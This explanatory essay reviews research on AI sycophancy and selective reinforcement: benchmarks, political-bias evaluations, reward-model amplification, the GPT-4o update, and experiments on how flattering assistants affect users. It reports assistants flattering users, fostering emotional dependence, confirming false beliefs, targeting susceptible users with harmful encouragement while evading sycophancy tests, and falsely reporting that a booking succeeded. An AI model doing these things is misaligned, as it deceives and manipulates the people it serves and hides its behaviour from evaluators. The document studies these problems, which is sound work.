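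The verdicts can be hard to interpret. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark. In one version, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. A sensible person could excuse both the anger and the evening out, but the test counts excusing both as sycophancy. The mother's version also describes a "much-needed night" with colleagues, so the two prompts differ in more than who is asking.

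A low score doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that blamed everyone would score zero. A model that cleared each party at random 40 per cent of the time would clear both in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of disputes, about the same as Claude and Gemini. Interpreting the score also requires knowing how often the model blamed both parties and how often it blamed only the party the forum had blamed.

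A model that did well for the right reasons would respond more favourably to the wronged person's account than to the wrongdoer's, whichever of them was typing. Most people would want this selectivity from an adviser, so it isn't always a fault. Making an assistant less sycophantic may even require making it more selective.

Klem and Peters repeated the test in 2026 with newer models from four companies, using 1,000 disputes. They compared the public apps with the application programming interface (API), which developers and most researchers use to send prompts directly to a model. ChatGPT cleared both parties 24 percentage points more often in the app, but DeepSeek cleared both in 82.3 per cent of disputes through the API and 43.0 per cent in the app. Three attempts in the app gave the same classification 91 per cent of the time.

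Companies often add instructions or other features to their apps, which may explain the gap, but the study couldn't identify which features mattered. Whatever the cause, a test through the API can be a poor guide to what the public receives.

Agreement may also depend on which way the user leans. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* describes sycophancy in moral judgements as asymmetric, and reports that it was weak or even negative when inducements were strongly positive. If that result holds up, an average across all users would hide a preference for some judgements over others. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, sided with both parties less often.

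Studies that borrow from the ELEPHANT benchmark sometimes leave out its comparison of replies to opposing sides. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), on how people disclose personal matters to chatbots, and *Sweet Talkers* (2026), on romantic advice, both omitted it because it didn't suit their designs. They kept the measures that score one reply at a time, which, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, count warmth as sycophancy. Those measures can show that an assistant is warm, but not whether it would have been equally warm to someone with the opposite view.

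### What memory adds

Many assistants can now draw on earlier conversations, so something a user said months ago may affect today's reply. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people and used them to test six models with and without memory. Some questions contained a factual mistake related to the user's interests, and others invited the model to take the user's side in a moral dilemma.

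Memory made the models much more agreeable. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to sycophancy, GPT-4o mini without memory scored 81.0 for factual mistakes and 83.4 for moral dilemmas. Its scores fell to 38.6 and 43.4 when it could retrieve passages from earlier conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores also fell on both measures, but by less.

These results show more agreement with whatever the user believes, but other questions in the benchmark come closer to measuring selection. When users asked about something unrelated to their stored interests, models with memory often brought those interests up anyway. On another 100-point scale, where higher scores mean fewer unnecessary personal references, GPT-4o mini scored between 38 and 78, depending on the memory system. Its nearly perfect score without memory is unsurprising, since it had no stored interests to bring up.

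Suppose a user once complained to an assistant about her sister. She later asks for holiday ideas, and the assistant suggests somewhere she could get away from her sister. The suggestion brings up a subject she hadn't raised this time and invites her to return to it. An assistant that did this often would favour subjects already in its memory over new ones, even if it had no preference about the subjects themselves.

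Hu and colleagues did not test whether memory leads models to favour one of a user's past opinions over another. They also connected separate memory tools to the models, and the memory systems that companies build into their assistants may work differently.

### Which values does Claude support?

Real conversations can show whether an assistant treats some values better than others. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for more than facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and label the values that users and Claude expressed.

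Claude supported the user's values in 42.7 per cent of these conversations, but many of the others contained no user values. In conversations that did contain them, Claude supported the values about 66 per cent of the time and acknowledged them neutrally 15 per cent of the time. It reframed them in 10 per cent, accepting the concern but steering towards another way of looking at it, and resisted them in 8 per cent.

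Claude was especially likely to strongly support the values "community building" and "empowerment", and to strongly resist "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism". This is direct evidence that an assistant in everyday use responds more favourably to some values than to others. Anthropic intended this, at least for the values Claude resisted, since these tended to come up when people were trying to get harmful or explicit material.

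The values that Claude reframed are more like the ones a counsellor might quietly discourage. Reframing was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships, where users often expressed values such as "honesty", "self-improvement" and "physical attractiveness". Claude tended to respond with values such as "emotional validation". Someone who asked how to become better-looking might have received a reply about accepting how they felt, which may be good advice but changes the subject.

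Claude also stated its own values more explicitly when it resisted or reframed a user's values than when it supported them. Selective support is therefore easier to miss in this respect than selective resistance, because users are less likely to learn what Claude favours when it encourages them than what it objects to when it refuses, for example, to help with hacking.

The study doesn't establish that the values caused the difference. Claude most often gave strong support when people wanted help with expressive or personal writing, and most often resisted strongly when they wanted something Anthropic forbids. It may have been responding to the request rather than the value. If so, it would have responded enthusiastically to "rule-breaking" in a children's story. The researchers also reported which values and responses occurred together more often than chance would predict, but with so many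 conversations, even a small difference in how Claude treated two values could pass that test.

Claude models also did the labelling, and they may be inclined to see Claude's replies as helpful. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations in 98.8 per cent of the cases they checked. This makes gross errors unlikely, but it is easier to agree that "honesty" is a fair label than to decide whether a reply supported honesty or gently redirected it.

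### Political opinions

A paired-prompt test gives a model two prompts that differ only in the view expressed and compares the replies. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published political bias evaluations that use this method or a similar one. These evaluations provide more direct evidence about selection than most work on sycophancy because they test whether a model treats opposing views alike.

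OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. According to MediaPost, the company compared replies to neutral, slightly liberal or conservative, and emotionally charged liberal or conservative prompts. By its standard, a prompt's slant should not affect the model's reasoning, coverage or facts, but the model could mirror the user's tone. That exception matters if, as the verbal conditioning experiments suggest, a listener's warmth can encourage a speaker without any argument. Mirroring everyone's tone equally would treat both sides alike, but a model could follow these rules on content and still sound warmer to one side.

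Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists five faults that the evaluation looked for. Two concern the user's view, which the model may dismiss or may mirror and amplify. The other three are giving the model's own opinions, covering the issue unevenly and refusing without good reason. A version of GPT-5 scored each reply from 0 for objective to 1 for heavily biased.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30 per cent less bias than earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) quotes the company as saying its models stayed "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Another article about the evaluation, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, says strongly charged liberal prompts affected the models more than conservative ones did.

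This difference suggests that the models were selective, but it is unclear which side they favoured. A model would receive a high bias score on angry liberals' prompts whether it encouraged them or scolded them. OpenAI said that bias most often took the form of personal opinions, uneven coverage or emotional escalation. Dismissing the user's view is not on that list, so encouragement is the more likely explanation. OpenAI would need to give separate scores for each type of bias on liberal and conservative prompts to settle this.

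OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including those about recipes and computer code. If 2 per cent of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent could mean that one political response in 200 was biased. This would still be a low rate, but a user who often discusses politics might see several biased responses in a year.

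Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade pairs of replies for even-handedness, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check, according to *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. When Anthropic examined the disagreement, it found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

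That small detail from an appendix describes the kind of selection that is hardest to notice. An assistant might write a full case for one side's policy but only politely acknowledge the other side's request. Neither reply contains anything hostile or false, so a grader that checks only for a helpful, neutral tone will rate the pair as even-handed, even though only the first user received a substantive answer.

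Developers have good reason to be careful about politics. In July 2025, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies not to buy AI systems that it considered "woke". Nobody has put similar pressure on developers to make their assistants treat reasons for and against a divorce alike, so an assistant's even-handedness about politics is weak evidence that it is even-handed about private decisions.

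### Expressions of attachment

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models respond when a user becomes attached to them. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, played the user in conversations of up to 12 exchanges. It took four roles, including Ray, a retired and recently widowed man looking for something to do. In some conversations the user gradually treated the assistant as human, grew emotionally attached to it or came to depend on it, and in others did all three. In the control conversations, the same characters did none of these.

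Two AI judges scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the attachment. According to the main judge, all eight models encouraged emotional attachment more when the user expressed it than in the control conversations. When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight had significantly higher overall scores, and the two exceptions were both versions of Claude. In a conversation about dependency, a model from xAI told the user, "Yes, come to me first".

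The second judge's scores were less alarming. When the user escalated in only one way, the two judges disagreed in 10 of 24 comparisons about whether a model's encouragement had risen significantly, and in seven of the 24 about whether it had gone up or down. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how they used the scale. The main judge gave 52.4 per cent of replies a score of 0, while the second judge gave only 8.9 per cent a 0 and usually chose 1 instead. The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with Claude Haiku 4.5 encouraging attachment least and an older xAI model most.

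The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the effects. The second judge, a model from OpenAI, put the models in nearly the same order as the main judge. This makes it less likely that Claude did well only because the main judge was the same Anthropic model that played the user.

Higher scores for attached users don't necessarily mean that the models responded more favourably to talk of attachment. In the control conversations, the user gave them few chances to accept affection or agree to replace a friend. A model that agreed with whatever the user said would score low in those conversations and high when the user declared love. To show that a model favours attachment, a study would have to compare its replies to "I'd rather talk to you than to my friends" with its replies to "I'd rather talk to my friends than to you". A model that responded warmly to the first remark but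 only briefly and politely to the second would be selective.

All eight models faced the same characters with the same instructions, but some kept their distance while others declared a lasting bond, so going along with the user isn't inevitable. An assistant that keeps its distance when users express attachment but readily helps with their homework is also selective, in a way Singh and colleagues would approve of.

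### Praise, length and follow-up questions

An assistant can also encourage a user through praise, a longer reply or an offer to do more. Researchers have begun to study praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues that whether praise is excessive depends on the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect of that user. It found excessive praise in 53.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's results on moral reasoning tasks and 67.7 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Such praise was most common in areas that call for social interpretation.

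If these results apply to ordinary conversations, a user who offers a moral argument may receive more undeserved praise than one who offers a calculation. This difference between subjects could encourage people to moralise more, but it does not show that a model praises arguments for one moral conclusion more than arguments for another. Models may also recognise poor work more easily when there is a correct answer.

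Users notice some of this themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025 in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. People complained that replies opened with lavish praise and closed with offers beginning "Would you like me to". One user deliberately suggested weak business ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported them all. Others reworded a question or pretended to be somebody else to see whether the answer changed, which is an informal paired-prompt test.

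In most of these complaints, users said the assistant praised them whatever they wrote. But the complaints come from users who had noticed a pattern and cared enough to discuss it. Someone whose assistant was slightly more enthusiastic about one side of a decision would have had less to notice and probably wouldn't have posted about it.

Reply length and follow-up questions have received much less attention, and none of these studies reports whether assistants write more or ask more questions after a user expresses one view than after the opposite view. Such differences could matter even when an assistant never says which view it prefers. If a user is unsure whether to leave her job, an offer to draft a resignation letter may encourage her to leave more than agreement that the job sounds bad. An assistant could make this offer whenever she leaned towards leaving, never offer to help her ask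 for a better role, and still get a perfect score on a test that measured only agreement and praise.

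## Where would an assistant's selectivity come from?

Rogers's theory of health gave him reasons to welcome insight in his clients, but an assistant can be selective without one. How it replies depends on people's ratings, users' feedback, the values its developer chose, the instructions of the business that deploys it and the conversation so far. Any of these could make it answer some statements more favourably than others.

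### Ratings and the reward model

In preference training, a developer usually uses people's choices between pairs of replies to train a reward model, a program that scores replies. The difference between two replies' scores predicts which one people would choose, and is usually the natural logarithm of the odds. If people choose one reply 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so its score is higher by ln 1.5, about 0.41. The developer then trains the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

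In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how this last step can enlarge a bias in the ratings. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose an assistant initially agrees with half of users' reasons for leaving a job and half of their reasons for staying. Raters choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time when the user gives a reason for leaving, and 52 per cent when the reason is for staying. If β is 5, and all agreeing replies to a message get one score and all other replies get another, the odds of agreement become (60/40)⁵, or 7.6, for leaving and (52/48)⁵, or 1.5, for staying. The assistant will then agree with 88 per cent of the reasons for leaving and 60 per cent of those for staying. Although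 nobody wrote a rule about resigning, an 8-point gap in the raters' choices has become a 28-point gap in how often the assistant agrees.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that raters favour agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest influences, though no feature changed the chance of choosing a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

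The effect on the models was mixed. Sharma and colleagues measured how often an assistant repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The assistant did this less often when they generated several replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest, but more often as Claude 2 was trained with much the same reward model. Some sycophancy was present before that stage of training, so ratings can't be the only cause.

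Newer work shows that the bias varies widely. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question on which the user had pushed for a wrong answer. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Selecting high-scoring replies then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one because the user suggested it. The rate ranged from 12 to 87 per cent, depending on the reward model and the test.

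*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest when the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that assistants flatter people because raters like flattery.

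On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which model's reply is better, the gap was 19.6 points for contested moral or interpersonal claims and 7.8 points for contested factual ones. An assistant trained on these votes might therefore support people's moral judgements more readily than their factual opinions. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the votes, or check whether voters preferred agreement with one moral conclusion over its opposite.

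It may also matter who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an agreeing reply because it seems supportive, or because they share the belief it agrees with. When users rate their own conversations, the second reason favours whatever each user already thinks, so Shapira and colleagues expect less sycophancy when separate people do the rating. That seems plausible, but using separate raters could replace some sycophancy with selectivity. If most of them would leave a bad job, for example, the assistant could become warmer towards leaving, whoever the user is.

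Rogers could have explained why he welcomed insight, but a reward model contains only a pattern in people's past choices, not the reasons for them. People may have chosen one reply for its tone and another for its length.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

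The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the changes, so the thumbs ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

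OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were favourable. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and users' preferences, the same kind of evidence that had probably helped cause the problem.

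The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Neither account says whether the updated model responded more favourably to angry remarks than to calm ones. It might have if people are quicker to reward a reply that matches their anger than one that matches their calm.

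### Training on users' approval

Caracena suspected that therapists learned to encourage talk of dependency because it kept clients coming back, although his data didn't support this. Training on users' approval could teach an assistant to be selective in much the same way.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings produced by another model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Some users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, while others rewarded sound advice. Its input also included background information that hinted at the kind of user.

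Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard sycophancy tests. An auditor who averaged its behaviour over all users could easily have missed the problem.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models. Half of their simulated users were susceptible, so they did not retest the 2 per cent result. Larger models were less likely to single out susceptible users for harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, but more likely to do so in the settings about general advice and politics. There, the models had no description of the user's character and had to rely on writing style, such as how much a message seemed to seek approval.

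The simulated users may not behave like real ones, and the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But there is some evidence that real users reward questionable replies too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with Claude that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. However, people choose whether to leave a rating, and some may want an assistant to decide for them.

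Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers can easily collect approval at the end of a reply but rarely observe whether the user regrets the advice weeks later. Training therefore optimises for approval. A counsellor is also tempted to seek a client's gratitude, but one who sees the client again next month may learn how the advice turned out.

### Values that a developer chooses

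Some selectivity is deliberate, because developers write down the qualities they want in an assistant and train it to show them. This practice comes closest to Rogers's theory of health, and it may explain why Claude strongly supported "community building" in the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied.

A value that sounds harmless can introduce an unintended preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had a Claude model write criteria for grading replies on each. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

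They then trained copies of a small Llama model, some to meet the criteria for a value and others the criteria for its opposite. At the end, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9 per cent of test messages, and those trained towards the opposites with 36.9 per cent. The largest gap for a single value was 6 percentage points, for supportiveness. The researchers had selected values likely to produce this effect. When they tried 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

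Those results concern agreement in general, but some values would favour particular choices. An assistant trained to value independence might respond more warmly to a user's plan to live alone than to her plan to move in with her parents, even if its developer had never considered where anyone should live.

In their study of feedback on Claude, Sharma and colleagues argue that assistants should help people discover their own values, and cite Rogers in support. Rogers shared that aim, but his recordings suggest that having it doesn't prevent selectivity.

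### Instructions from the business that deploys it

A business that builds a service on someone else's model usually writes its own system prompt. A recruitment site might tell its assistant to be encouraging about new opportunities. A user who asked whether to leave her job would not normally see that instruction. A counsellor at an alcohol clinic also works for an employer with a goal, but the clients know what that goal is.

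A short instruction can have a large effect. *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) tested two models on 437 common misconceptions, with the user becoming more insistent over three turns. Telling the models to be truthful reduced sycophantic replies from 9.6 to 2.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 46.0 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model graded its own replies, which is a weakness, although Gemini's grades matched almost all of Claude's in a sample. On Gemini, the simple instruction worked better than Shah's elaborate system, which left 14.2 per cent of replies sycophantic.

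The role a prompt assigns can also matter. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the models in the general advice setting that they were therapists, the larger models no longer showed more harmful favouritism than the smaller ones.

None of these experiments tested an instruction to favour one side of a user's decision. But if a short instruction can make a model less agreeable in general, another could probably make it agree more readily when a user favours resigning.

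### The conversation so far

A language model bases each reply on the text it has received, including what the user has said. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to the user is one case of this process. When a user's belief conflicted with a claim from an apparently reliable source in the same prompt, models agreed with the source more often. This suggests that they give unsupported opinions too much weight, rather than favouring the user in particular.

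Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the profile directly before the user's message increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

The models also responded to the user's manner. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately 34.2 per cent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed very open to it, so the users who most needed a correction were less likely to get one. A client who bristles at every challenge may similarly train a counsellor to agree, and the counsellor may carry that habit to the next client. An assistant without a memory normally starts afresh in each conversation, but a user's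 rating may affect how the developer trains the next version.

When a user and an assistant influence each other, their conversation can become one-sided even if the assistant is fair. Suppose 60 per cent of a user's reasons would favour leaving her job if nobody influenced her. The assistant develops every reason at the same rate, so 60 per cent of its elaborations also favour leaving, 10 points above an even split. Suppose each point above an even split adds half a point to her original 60 per cent. Her next set of reasons will be 65 per cent in favour of leaving, the one after that 67.5 per cent, and the share will settle at 70 per cent. If each point added a full point, the share would keep rising until all her reasons favoured leaving. The size of the effect is invented, and it could be close to zero in practice.

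### Why the cause matters for the remedy

The assistant doesn't need an aim of its own in any of these cases. Its training and the text of the conversation are enough to make some replies more likely than others. Asking an assistant why it favoured one side may therefore not reveal the cause. When Williams and colleagues had one of their models reason before replying, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, although training had rewarded only the user's approval.

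Reducing sycophancy won't necessarily reduce selectivity. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. For each prompt, they derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. They consider per-prompt penalties impractical at scale, so they also describe a single penalty for all prompts.

The same arithmetic applies to the job question, even though neither side of it is false. The assistant in the earlier example agreed with 88 per cent of the reasons for leaving and 60 per cent of those for staying. A single penalty of 0.24 would bring its average agreement back to the original 50 per cent, but it would then agree with 69 per cent of the reasons for leaving and 31 per cent of those for staying. The gap would grow from 28 points to 38, yet a test of average agreement would show that the penalty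 had worked perfectly. To remove the gap, the developer would first have to notice it, then set a penalty of 0.41 for agreeing with reasons for leaving and 0.08 for agreeing with reasons for staying.

Removing bad examples from the training data can also lead the assistant to learn a different bad behaviour. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, the assistant's attempts to book a ticket failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Filtering out conversations that a second model judged harmful stopped the lying, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than lying, and closer to the steering a counsellor might do without noticing.

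If the selectivity came from a recruitment site's instructions, fixing the ratings would do little, but the site could quickly change the instructions. Fixing the ratings also wouldn't stop a fair assistant from amplifying a user's existing leaning. To reduce that, the developer could withhold the user's profile when a question calls for an independent opinion, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. Making the model less sensitive to what users say is riskier. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* warns that this could make the model less responsive to context altogether, in which case it might miss a user's remark that she has already resigned.

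## Do an assistant's responses change what users believe and do?

An assistant can favour some of a user's statements without affecting the user. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers would have to vary which statements the assistant favours and count users' later statements, as in Skinner's test. None of the main experiments on AI assistants did this, and possibly nobody has.

In these experiments, researchers varied how agreeable an assistant was, or which facts it offered, and then asked people what they believed, intended or preferred. The results can show that an assistant's replies affect users, but not that users come to make the favoured statements more often, which is the kind of effect Greenspoon measured by counting plural nouns.

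### Advice about a quarrel

Some of the clearest effects come from experiments on personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, describes three of them, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, people imagined they had posted about a dispute on Reddit and the forum had blamed them. They read a reply that either justified the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a quarrel of their own for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

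The table compares people who received the supportive replies with people who received the critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

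In the live conversations, the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling in the right, and half a point for willingness to apologise, put things right or change. The willingness ratings measure intentions, and nobody checked who later apologised.

People also rated the supportive assistant's replies 9 per cent higher in quality than the critical one's, trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions, according to the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They described it as fair or objective about as often as others described the critical assistant that way.

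The live experiment had no neutral assistant. The critical assistant may have made people doubt themselves as much as the supportive one reassured them, so the one-point difference probably overstates the effect of support alone. But selective reinforcement depends on the contrast between favourable and unfavourable replies, which the experiment did measure. It suggests that if an assistant backed one user's account of a quarrel and criticised another's, the two users would end up about a point apart.

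The supportive assistant also mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person might see things. The counsellor made the same kind of omission by leaving out the pleasant Sunday with the client's mother. The analysis was exploratory, so it doesn't establish that the assistant's omissions made people less willing to apologise.

A friendly style made no reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But each person read only one reply, in one style, so this result doesn't show whether people are steered by an assistant that is warmer after some remarks than after others.

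### Praise and one-sided facts

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tried to separate the effect of praise from the effect of information. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that questioned it or one with no special instructions, while a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

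Short conversations with the affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also led people to rate themselves higher, relative to the average person, on intelligence, empathy and other good qualities. In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts for or against the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts mainly explained why attitudes became more extreme and certain, and the validation mainly explained how much people enjoyed the conversation.

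So an assistant could stop flattering its users and still influence them through the facts it chooses to mention. People would probably enjoy it less, but they might not think it was biased. Participants in these experiments considered the affirming chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths varied the choice of information most directly in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). They recruited 557 people for a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which the player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. In this version the rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "goes up by two".

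Each person played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In every round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. For one group, the assistant chose later sequences that fitted the person's guess, so somebody who said "goes up by two" might see 8, 10, 12. For a second group, it chose sequences that broke the guess, such as 2, 8, 14. A third group saw random even numbers. For a fourth, the assistant had no instructions about which sequences to show.

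| How the assistant chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary assistant had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm. More than nine in ten of its users ended with a wrong rule, yet on average they had become more confident. In a fifth group, whose assistant praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8 per cent of users found the rule.

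The result for confidence is stronger than the result for discovery. Confidence differed by about one standard deviation between people who saw fitting sequences and people who saw breaking ones, whereas the difference in discovery rates, 8.4 against 14.1 per cent, could be chance. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those who saw fitting sequences. Even if a similar share of the random group gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be roughly 25 per cent.

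Surprisingly, random sequences worked better than sequences chosen to prove people wrong, perhaps because random even numbers can disprove several wrong rules at once. A chosen sequence such as 2, 8, 14 disproves "goes up by two", but it still rises in equal steps, so a player can move to another rule that is too narrow.

Batista and Griffiths also showed mathematically why examples that fit a user's guess don't help her find the right rule. Suppose she assigns a probability to each possible rule, picks a guess in proportion to those probabilities, and receives an example the assistant generates from that guess. Averaged over all the guesses and examples, updating leaves her belief in each rule unchanged. Across many users, no more people favour the right rule than at the start. But any one user who keeps seeing examples generated from the same guess will grow increasingly certain of it.

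Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying selection itself, because what the assistant showed depended on what the person had just said. But it measured confidence and accuracy, and people made only three guesses each, so it provides little evidence about what they would talk about next.

### How an ideal reasoner can drift

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who reasons perfectly, without wishful thinking, could be misled in the same way. In their model, one user talks to one assistant about a question with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is dangerous or safe. The vaccine is in fact safe, but the user's prior, her belief before the conversation, is 50 per cent for each answer. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

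1. The user states a view, choosing at random in proportion to her belief. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so in 60 per cent of such rounds.
2. The assistant privately sees two facts. Each one independently points towards the true answer with probability 3/5 and towards the false answer with probability 2/5.
3. The assistant reports one fact. With probability π it chooses the report that will most strengthen the view she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
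4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the assistant always picks at random.

A report that points towards danger is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe, so she multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5 after each such report and divides them by 1.5 after each report that points towards safety. To become 99 per cent sure of danger, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes 12 more reports of danger than of safety (1.5¹² is about 130).

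Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, using a version of the model in which the assistant may invent facts. Almost no users became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood when π was 0, but half did when π was 1. The increase was already significant at π = 0.1.

The version in which the assistant never says anything false is closer to selective reflection. The table shows an invented conversation of this kind, in which the assistant always reflects selectively.

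| Round | The user says | The two facts | The assistant reports | Her belief in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous | One each way | Danger | 60% |
| 2 | Dangerous | One each way | Danger | 69% |
| 3 | Safe | Both safety | Safety | 60% |
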